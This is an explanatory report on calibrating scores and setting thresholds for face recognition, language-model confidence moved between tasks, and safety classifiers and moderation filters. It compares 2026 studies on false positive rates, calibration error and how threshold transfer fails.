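Converting scores into probabilities also leaves a threshold's unequal error rates as they were. Suppose a vendor converts a similarity score of 0.40 into a probability of 90 percent, and that higher scores always get higher probabilities. A deployer that replaces a threshold of 0.40 with one of 90 percent then accepts exactly the same pairs as before. In general, if *g* is an increasing mapping, *s* a score and *t* the threshold,

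$$s \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s) \ge g(t)$$

Each group therefore keeps its previous false match rate and miss rate. In the example with groups A and B, the vendor could change the stated probability from 90 to 82 percent. This would make it correct for group B and even less accurate for group A, without changing the order of the pairs. The deployer can choose a stricter threshold, but it could have done that with the raw scores.

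The mapping can change which pairs pass at a given overall error rate only if it uses more information than the score. Group labels would provide that information, but Geradts advises against using them in evidence, partly because a laboratory would have to establish and verify the suspect's group.

### Adaptive Calibration

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) instead uses the positions of the two faces in the embedding space, the space of all possible face vectors. In regions where the model saw few faces during training, a given similarity score may be weaker or stronger evidence of a match than elsewhere. Adaptive Calibration learns these differences from labeled pairs, without data on anyone's demographic group.

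For each pair, the method takes the similarity score *s* and the midpoint *m* of the two face vectors. The simplest version feeds both into a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot m + cs + b)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a match, and the method learns *w*, *c* and *b* from the labeled pairs. Suppose *c* is 20 and two pairs both have a similarity of 0.40, so the similarity term is 8 for each. If the other two terms add to −7 for one pair and −9 for the other, the probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. A probability threshold of 50 percent would accept only the first pair, while a threshold on similarity would accept both or neither.

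Brown and Russell also tested a version with a small neural network and one that accounts for how crowded the space is around the midpoint. They compared all three versions with earlier methods on nine combinations of three photo collections and three recognition models. They judged the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a match and 0 otherwise). In seven of the nine combinations, a version of Adaptive Calibration had the best Brier score in the group with the worst probabilities, among the methods that need no group labels.

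Better probabilities did little to equalize errors across groups at a threshold. The table gives results on RFW for one widely used recognition model, ArcFace R100. Its first row shows how often a pair of photos of the same person scores above a pair showing different people, in the group where this happens least.

| | Original score | Logistic version | Crowding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, worst group | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
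| Same-person pairs accepted at an overall false match rate of 0.1% | 61.2% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Gap between groups in that share | 9.9 points | 8.1 points | 18.0 points |
| Gap between groups in false match rate at an overall rate of 1% | 1.8 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

The crowding version ranked pairs best but nearly doubled the gap between groups in missed matches at the strict threshold. The logistic version narrowed that gap slightly. Neither changed the gap in false matches by more than the variation between test runs. The test is too small to measure the false match gap at stricter thresholds. Each run had only about 300 pairs of different people per group, so a single false match changes a group's rate by about a third of a percentage point. Police searches of large databases need false match rates far below 0.1 percent, so these results are of little use for judging such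 searches.

The amount of data needed depends on the version. On one collection, the logistic version ranked pairs about as well with 600 labeled pairs as with 5,400. The neural network kept improving with more pairs but still did worse than the simpler versions. The pairs must also include enough people from each group. Brown and Russell tested this by removing African faces from the calibration data, which originally held about 5,400 such pairs.

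| African pairs kept | Brier score, ordinary calibration | Logistic version | Crowding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0745 | 0.0659 | 0.0745 |
| 10% (about 540) | 0.0753 | 0.0732 | 0.0834 |
| 5% (about 270) | 0.0753 | 0.0771 | 0.0876 |

With about 270 African pairs, both versions of the method gave African faces worse probabilities than an ordinary mapping from the score alone. A vendor that calibrates mostly on one population could therefore harm the people the method is supposed to help, and would not notice without group labels in its test data.

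Brown and Russell warn that a correction learned on one set of images may not carry over to another camera system or population. A deployer would therefore need labeled pairs from its own cameras. It would also need the face vectors, so a customer that receives only a similarity score from its vendor can't use the method. Error rates can differ between groups even when the probabilities are accurate within every group, so the deployer would still have to measure each group's errors at its chosen threshold.

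## Language model confidence carried from one task to another

The same language model may summarize contracts, grade essays and answer medical questions. A deployer that sets a confidence threshold on one of these tasks can easily reuse it on another, or keep it after rewording the instructions. Experiments from 2026 show that such a threshold can accept far too many wrong answers or reject most of the right ones.

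### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, developers usually average the probabilities across tokens, but the average also depends on how predictable the wording is. A deployer can instead ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. A separate predictor, trained on earlier answers, can also estimate how reliable a new answer is.

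Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared all four in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on math problems and factual questions. They trained one of their predictors without an answer key, by asking the model each practice question twice and training the predictor to forecast whether the two answers would agree.

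The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Source of confidence | Responses needed per question in use | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
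| Stated percentage | 2 | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with repeated answers | about 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Predictor trained on an answer key | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Recalibration cut the calibration error of the token probabilities by about two-thirds but did not improve how well they ranked answers. Agreement across repeated answers gave the best ranking, but it takes a lot of computation and is also perfect when a model makes the same mistake every time. Stated percentages did poorly even though the researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for getting them.

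Anyone with access to a model can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or repeat a question, but token probabilities are available only if the vendor returns them. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used stated confidence instead for five large models accessed through Alibaba's cloud service, "because of API constraints". A trained predictor may get around this limit. Zollo and colleagues used a small open model to build a version that takes only the question and the response as input, and it did about as well as one that uses the answering model's internal state.

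### What post-training does to calibration

After a model has learned to predict text, vendors post-train it to be useful, for example by rewarding answers that people like or that a program can verify. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training can damage calibration. The model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, but much less closely afterward.

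Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper from the AI company Cohere, provide newer evidence on stated confidence. They trained models on math problems with different rewards and then tested them on new math problems and on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC |
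|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 54.0% | 0.248 | 0.626 |
| Reward for right answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.503 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made it more accurate but made its confidence nearly useless. This is unsurprising because the reward does not penalize 99 percent confidence in a wrong answer. The starting model had already gone through some post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of one further stage.

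The remedy in the last row adds a reward of $1-(p-c)^2$, where *p* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For questions the model gets right 60 percent of the time, stating 60 percent gives an average reward of 0.76, and stating 99 percent gives 0.61. CALIBER also has the model estimate its chances before reasoning, and compares that estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed.

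Post-training therefore does not have to ruin calibration, but a buyer can't tell from a model's accuracy which kind of training it had. A low calibration error also doesn't show that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. One competing method in the same experiment reached an ECE of 0.023 on math, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, because the model gave nearly the same confidence for every answer.

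### Computing a threshold for a target error rate

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The deployer cares about the share of cases the model answers and the error rate among those answers. Conformal risk control methods use labeled examples to choose a threshold that keeps this error rate below a target.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to model judges, language models that read two responses to a request and pick the better one. Developers use them to rank and train models. Judges often favor whichever response comes first, so SCOPE runs the judge twice, swapping the order, and averages the two probabilities. If a judge picks a response with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, its confidence in that response is 0.75.

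The next step is to try different thresholds on examples that humans have labeled. With a target error rate $\alpha$, the number of errors among the accepted judgments must satisfy

$$\text{errors} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted} - 1$$

SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that passes. Suppose the target is 10 percent and a deployer has 1,000 labeled comparisons:

| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Errors | Errors allowed | Passes |
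|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 12 | 29 | yes |
| 90% | 500 | 45 | 49 | yes |
| 85% | 620 | 70 | 61 | no |

The deployer would choose 90 percent. Subtracting 1 allows for a possible error on the next, unseen case. With fewer than ten accepted judgments, no threshold can pass at this target, even with no errors.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that a new case shuffled in with the labeled ones would be statistically indistinguishable from them. The proof uses this assumption to treat the new case's expected error as an average over the whole shuffled set. When the new cases are harder, that step fails, and the labeled examples no longer limit the error rate. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so a particular deployer may have a somewhat higher error rate.

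Without a shift, SCOPE works well. Badshah and colleagues tested four open judge models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that humans have rated. Accepting every judgment with at least 90 percent confidence gave error rates between 18 and 25 percent. SCOPE reduced them to just under 10 percent, while the judges still decided between 25 and 54 percent of the comparisons. Fifty labeled examples were enough to keep the average error rate below the target.

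Mistakes in the calibration labels mostly reduce the number of answers a judge gives. When the researchers flipped 5 percent of the labels at random, the largest judge decided 15 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons, down from 55 percent, and its error rate fell to about 5 percent.

### Judges moved to a harder benchmark

Badshah and colleagues also set each judge's confidence threshold for 10 percent error on one benchmark and applied it to another. RewardBench was the easiest of the three benchmarks, with judges picking the response humans preferred in 81 to 89 percent of comparisons. They did so in 74 to 81 percent on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes.

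| Threshold set on | Used on | Error rate, four judges | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 15.7–19.3% | 60–98% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 14.9–20.3% | 63–98% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 3.5–5.3% | 35–67% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 3.8–6.7% | 44–71% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 7.9–9.9% | 29–58% |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 9.9–12.2% | 40–56% |

Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate judge on RewardBench, had the highest error rate, at 20.3 percent. Its error rate on RewardBench was only 10.6 percent without a threshold, so a threshold that rejected 2 percent of its judgments was enough to meet the target. On Chatbot Arena, where it was wrong about 21 percent of the time, the same threshold again rejected about 2 percent and barely reduced its error rate. The weakest judge had needed a much stricter threshold on RewardBench, and its error rate on Chatbot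 Arena was lower, at 14.9 percent.

A vendor's test can therefore be least informative about confidence scores when the product performs best, because a threshold may meet its target while accepting nearly every case. Such a result gives little evidence of whether the scores can filter out errors. A deployer should ask what share of cases the vendor's threshold rejected, as well as what error rate it achieved.

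In the opposite direction, Qwen2.5-32B decided 67 percent of the RewardBench comparisons with a threshold from MT-Bench, when it could have decided 98 percent within the error target. Monitoring errors would not reveal this loss, because the error rate was only 3.5 percent. Badshah and colleagues say that thresholds transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult. That is roughly right, although three of the four judges slightly exceeded 10 percent error on MT-Bench with thresholds from Chatbot Arena.

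The judges are open models from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors on all three benchmarks. But higher accuracy wouldn't remove the problem, since the judge with the best RewardBench results had the weakest filter.

### From MMLU-Pro to ARC

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, then applied them to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each. The target was again 10 percent error, but their method also requires 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below that target.

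Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8 percent of the ARC questions with a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.5 percent with a threshold set on ARC. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, answered none with their MMLU-Pro thresholds, but 85 and 29 percent, respectively, with their ARC thresholds. MMLU-Pro is so hard for models of this size that they could answer almost none of it within the target, and the resulting thresholds were far too strict for easier questions.

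Labels from the new task solved most of the problem for Llama. The table gives the percentage of ARC questions it answered.

| Labeled ARC questions | Threshold from ARC labels alone | From ARC labels and MMLU-Pro data together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 32.7 |
| 50 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 35.8 |
| 250 | 68.2 | 38.6 |
| 500 | 70.4 | 41.7 |

By the 3/*n* rule, 25 labels are too few to support any threshold at this target, even with no errors. The vendor's old data helped when local labels were very scarce. From 100 labels on, it made the model perform worse, so a deployer with that many would do better to discard the vendor's data.

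Another of their transfers is weak evidence about transfer. When they moved thresholds between two sets of open-ended trivia questions, the models answered nothing, and adding 500 labels from the new set did not help. A more likely reason than a failed transfer is that no threshold could keep these models' errors below 10 percent on such questions.

### A harder mix of the same questions

A threshold can also fail when the questions come from the same benchmark but the mix of difficulty changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a mix that was half hard and only 17 percent easy. They repeated this 500 times with new random samples, and the error rate exceeded 10 percent in 47 percent of the trials for Qwen, 32 percent for Llama and 15 percent for Gemma.

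These figures sound worse than the underlying error rates. Qwen's error rate averaged 9.9 percent across the trials, so most of the overruns must have been modest. Even without any shift, the three models had exceeded the target in 9 to 11 percent of trials, instead of the intended 5 percent. Some of those overruns probably reflect chance in the test samples. The method also tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest that passes, so a threshold that is too loose is more likely to pass by chance than it would be in a single 95 percent test.

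The researchers defined hard questions as those on which the model itself was least confident. That definition could have produced the failure by itself, so they repeated the test using another model's confidence to measure difficulty. The overruns fell to 31 percent for Qwen but rose to 36 percent for Llama and 39 percent for Gemma, so the effect does not depend on the original definition.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut the overruns to between 0 and 11 percent of trials. The paper's full method adds a guarantee that covers all groups at once, by applying a stricter confidence level to each. In a test without a shift, this guarantee reduced the share of questions Qwen answered from 85 to 48 percent. Its error rate fell to 1.8 percent, far below the 10 percent the deployer was willing to accept.

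### A reworded prompt

Deployers change their prompts more often than their models. Salem and colleagues tested whether a confidence threshold still works when the prompt changes, using Qwen on ARC. With the original prompt, the model answered 87 percent of the questions and got 7.3 percent of those wrong. More formal wording made little difference. At the same threshold, a prompt that told the model to reason step by step raised the error rate to 20.3 percent.

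Meanwhile, the share of questions the model answered fell from 87 to 67 percent. A deployer tracking only how often the model declined to answer would have concluded that the new prompt made it more careful, although its error rate had nearly tripled. Fitting a new threshold on answers to the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 percent, but the model then answered only 36 percent of the questions.

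Salem and colleagues say the failure occurred because the reasoning prompt spread the model's probability over more options, but they did not test this. That would explain why the model answered fewer questions, but not why a fifth of the answers it still gave were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the score comes from the probabilities of the answer letters, which may mean little when the prompt asks the model to reason before choosing one.

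### Other languages and subjects

Zollo and colleagues fitted their calibration on math problems in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested it on problems in the other groups. They also tested how calibration carried over between two sets of math problems and among three sets of factual questions. The table shows the ECE after each kind of shift.

| Source of confidence | New language | New math problems | New factual questions |
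|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Stated percentage | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with repeated answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Recalibrated token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.045 on math when the calibration and test problems came from the same set. When the test problems came from the other set, the average was 0.140, worse than with no recalibration. As with temperature scaling in the Ovadia study, a correction can do harm when the data change. The trained predictor also lost accuracy, but it still beat the raw probabilities in all three columns.

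Agreement held up best because the deployer measures it afresh for each question, which requires about 100 responses, and doesn't rely on old data. The languages tested included Arabic, Russian, Indonesian and several from western Europe, but none with very little training text, so the results may be too optimistic for smaller languages.

Finlay and colleagues used only math to train their models to state honest percentages, but they also tested the models on TriviaQA, which contains general trivia, and SimpleQA, which contains obscure factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong.

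| Questions | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The calibration both models learned on math partly carried over to SimpleQA. They remained far better calibrated there than versions rewarded only for right answers, whose expected calibration errors were 0.79 and 0.94. But their stated confidence was still off by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, whereas a deployer who had seen only the math results would have expected 2 or 3.

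### Other agents

Some confidence scores come from a second system that monitors the first. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a predictor that uses a coding agent's log to estimate, during a run, whether the agent will succeed. Once the predictor's confidence in success or failure reaches 95 percent, the operator can stop the run and save the cost of the remaining steps. Cao tested the predictor on each of ten agents after training it on the other nine, using 4,989 runs on a set of 500 software problems.

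Overall, the threshold transferred well for predictions of success. The predictor's average confidence in these predictions was 96.6 percent, and 94.6 percent of them were right. For runs by gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, only 78.3 percent were right. That agent's runs accounted for fewer than a tenth of the success predictions but about 51 of the 132 wrong ones.

Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy arose because gpt-5-mini solved a different share of the problems than the agents in the training data. Correcting for this difference in base rates reduced the gap from 19 to 14 percentage points. In a follow-up with the same correction, raising the threshold from 90 to 97.5 percent increased the gap from 11 to 17 points.

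The evidence did not support Cao's expectation that such failures might be common. When one predictor scored two new agents, its calibration gaps for them typically differed by only 2 to 4 points. The only persistent errors were the one for gpt-5-mini and one in predictions of failure for Anthropic's claude-opus-4.6. On a second benchmark, the predictor never reached the confidence needed to call a success for gpt-5-mini, and the result for claude-opus-4.6 was too imprecise to confirm the pattern. An operator can therefore expect a threshold to work for most new agents, but cannot identify the exceptions from the average, so each new agent needs its own check.

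### Whether rankings survive

A common reply to results like these is that a shift distorts the confidence values but leaves their order largely intact. According to She and colleagues, this view comes from a 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues on rank-preserving calibration. If the view is right, a deployer can keep the vendor's scores and needs only enough local labels to move the threshold.

Several experiments support the reply. Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on math, ranked its answers on TriviaQA as well as it had on math, although its calibration error tripled. The judges in the SCOPE experiments also ranked their judgments usefully on all three benchmarks. Using Chatbot Arena labels to set a new threshold for Qwen2.5-32B lowered its error rate there from 20.3 to 9.9 percent, and the model still decided 55 percent of the comparisons.

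The biomedical study by She and colleagues is the strongest evidence against carrying language model confidence from one task to another. They tested a common design in which a model answers directly when it is confident and otherwise looks up medical literature first. They tested the main model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 questions from each of three sets.

| Questions | Accuracy without lookup | With lookup every time | AUROC of confidence |
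|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Health and biology (MMLU-Pro) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, where looking things up helped most, the model's confidence ranked the answers no better than chance. The best threshold triggered a literature search for every question. Five ways of correcting the scores raised the AUROC to 0.507 at most.

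She and colleagues also compared five sources of confidence on 200 of the specialist questions. Agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.522. Token probabilities and stated confidence scored about 0.39, which would mean that more confident answers were more often wrong. That last result is uncertain because the paper gives one token-probability measure as 0.39, 0.45 and 0.51 on this question set. Only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so chance alone could move the AUROC by 0.1. The 500-question result is more certain, with a margin of error of about 0.07, and rules out an AUROC close to the 0.78 on the licensing exam.

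Part of the collapse was unavoidable. The specialist questions have ten options, so random guessing would get 10 percent right, and the model got only 14.8 percent. If the model could solve some questions and guessed at random on the rest, nearly two-thirds of its right answers were lucky guesses, which no confidence score could distinguish from unlucky ones. Even a score that perfectly separated guesses from solved questions would have had an AUROC of only about 0.68.

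The five larger models did much better on the specialist questions, so guessing can't explain their results. The table gives the AUROC of their stated confidence on each set of 200 questions.

| Model | MedQA: accuracy | AUROC | MedXpertQA: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
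| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

By the same reasoning, GLM-5.1 could have reached about 0.93 on the specialist questions if it had given its guesses lower confidence than its other answers, but it scored 0.538. Three of the five models ranked their answers well on the licensing exam and much worse on specialist medicine. The other two were already near chance on the exam, so their results reflect a poor source of confidence rather than the effect of a shift. All five models stated their confidence as percentages, which was the weakest source of confidence in the comparison by Zollo and colleagues. In the SCOPE experiments, the judges' stated confidence also had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 even without a shift. Token probabilities or repeated answers might have ranked these five models' answers better.

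Confidence rankings seem to degrade less when the topic changes than when questions approach the limit of what the model can do. GPQA fits this pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 38 percent of its questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.585, while the larger model answered 58 percent correctly, with an AUROC of 0.731. SimpleQA fits less well, because both models kept an AUROC of about 0.67 with only 5 percent of answers correct. A deployer can't infer ranking quality from accuracy alone and has to measure it on labeled cases from its own task. She and colleagues suggest distrusting confidence when the AUROC is below 0.55.

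When confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the error rate among accepted answers is about the same at every threshold. Local calibration then protects the deployer only by rejecting almost every answer. Badshah and colleagues saw this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in reasoning, math and coding, where their smallest judge had an AUROC of 0.583. That judge decided only 2.3 percent of the comparisons when it was calibrated on JudgeBench itself for 10 percent error.

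## Moderation scores and safety classifiers for language models

Many language model products run a separate safety classifier, which scores users' requests and the model's replies for harmful content. The deployer sets the threshold at which the product blocks content or sends it to a reviewer. A false positive here is a harmless request or reply that the classifier flags.

### From a score to a blocked request

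The French AI company Mistral offers a typical filter. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a classifier scores each request in 11 categories, such as violence, self-harm and tailored medical advice, before the request reaches the language model. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the deployer can set a threshold for each category. In one example, a request scores 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1, so the server blocks it and returns an error.

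A request has to pass every category, so false positives add up. If each of the 11 categories wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the filter would block 1.1 percent of them. Deployers can also configure Mistral's server to block requests whenever the classifier fails to respond, including harmless ones, whatever the threshold.

OpenAI scores replies as well as requests, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A deployer might block the highest scores, send a middle band to human reviewers and let the rest through. OpenAI returns a reply's scores only once the reply is complete, which is too late to block it if the product shows it while the model is still writing.

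Guard models are language models that developers have trained to moderate content. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a written policy as input, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the text violates the policy. On its Bedrock service, AWS reports one of four confidence levels, from none to high, and the deployer picks a filter strength. The deployer doesn't have to choose a numeric threshold, but AWS sets the boundaries between levels.

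### What vendors say the scores mean

OpenAI had earlier warned against reading its moderation scores as probabilities, but in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it said that a new model's scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a violation and would be more consistent across future models.

A deployer can't determine from the published test results how far to rely on the 2024 claim. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank harmful text above harmless text across all thresholds. The figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Mistral publishes the same measure for its internal test set, and chose the default thresholds that performed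 best on that set. None of these figures shows how many harmless requests a given threshold would block.

The meaning of a score also depends on the base rate. Perspective API, a toxicity filter from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, became the standard tool for research on online abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalized its scores to a data set that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity on that set, it would mean a chance of about 2 percent on a forum where one comment in 100 is toxic.

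### Curated prompts and real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) measured what happens to false positives when a deployer sets a threshold on tidy test prompts and then uses it on real users. The study tested five detectors that look for prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, running each with four open chat models. Four of the detectors read signals inside the language model, and the fifth measures how unusual the wording is.

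They scored 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and set each threshold at the score that 5 percent of them exceeded. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. These are the false positive rates on ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
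| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Unusual wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5 percent, though one reached only 5.2 percent. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a rate to about 9 percent, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table exceed this.

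The detectors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so thresholds calibrated on Dolly were too low for real traffic and produced too many false positives. The small number of calibration prompts was not the cause, since MTK had a lower false positive rate when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. With thresholds set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts were between 3.2 and 5.4 percent.

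AUROC, the usual summary metric for such detectors, can't show this problem because it measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. MTK had a high average AUROC on Llama-2, 0.935, but its false positive rate was 23.6 percent with the Dolly threshold and 5.4 percent with the ToxicChat threshold.

AUROC can also stay the same when every score moves. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, and a deployer sets the threshold so that 5 percent of them exceed it. If harmful and harmless prompts in real traffic both score one standard deviation higher than in the test, the AUROC doesn't change, but the false positive rate rises to 26 percent.

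The study covers older, small models and research detectors, so its exact rates are weak evidence about commercial filters. But *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that process both images and text. Thresholds set for a 5 percent false positive rate on one data set missed that target on another in 20 of 32 configurations, and the rate reached 79 percent in the worst case. New thresholds set on the second data set met the target every time, but they were tested on the same examples used to set them.

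The performance of commercial filters also varies widely between data sets. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of these filters in 2024. The table shows how often each one flagged harmless text.

| Filter | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
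| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

A publisher that tested Perspective on Civil Comments would expect about 3 false positives per 100 harmless posts, but it would get 42 on HateXplain. Some of the variation comes from the labels, because the data sets define hate speech differently. The figures for OpenAI predate its September 2024 moderation model.

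### A million harmless requests a day

Small differences in the false positive rate matter at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose a deployer receives 1 million harmless requests a day and plans for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, so it expects the filter to block 1,000 of them. If the actual rate is 1 percent, the filter blocks 10,000. At one minute each, reviewing the blocked requests would take about 167 hours of work a day instead of 17.

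If the traffic also includes 1,000 harmful requests a day and the filter catches 900 of them, about half of all blocks are wrong at the planned rate, and 92 percent are wrong at the actual rate.

A tenfold overrun is plausible, even though MTK exceeded its target by at most 5.4 times. If scores are bell-shaped, a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation raises a planned 5 percent rate to 19 percent, which is within MTK's range. The same shift raises a planned 0.1 percent rate to 1 percent, so it exceeds the stricter target by a larger factor.

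Thresholds with low false positive rates also take more data to set. At a rate of 0.1 percent, only one in 1,000 harmless prompts should exceed the threshold, so a sample of 200 usually contains none that do and can't show where the threshold belongs. By the 3/*n* rule, setting it takes about 3,000 harmless prompts.

### Are guard models calibrated?

Guard models are better calibrated than general-purpose models at the same task, but they still make confident mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general-purpose models and four guards on the same items from public safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. The general-purpose models flagged 33 percent of harmless items on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guards' training data, the guards' expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose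 models.

Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, flagged 85 percent of harmless items. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, so its confidence was much less reliable on the items where false positives occur.

Temperature scaling reduced the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu concludes that a deployer can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. But Hu's data are split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, and few deployers receive such a mix. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 50 percent unchanged, so it can't make the downward correction needed when harmful requests are rarer.

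Accuracy is again a poor guide to whether confidence scores are reliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces its own guard model, reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more errors than the new guard at over 90 percent confidence, and raising a threshold to 90 percent would not remove those errors.

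A guard's false positive rate depends on the prompts used to test it. *Exstill* (2026), a company's report on its own products, includes tests on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 18 and 29 percent of one set and between 73 and 91 percent of the other. The second set consists of the hardest thousand prompts from a larger collection, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false positives. Still, a vendor can report a low or high false positive rate for the same guard by choosing the test.

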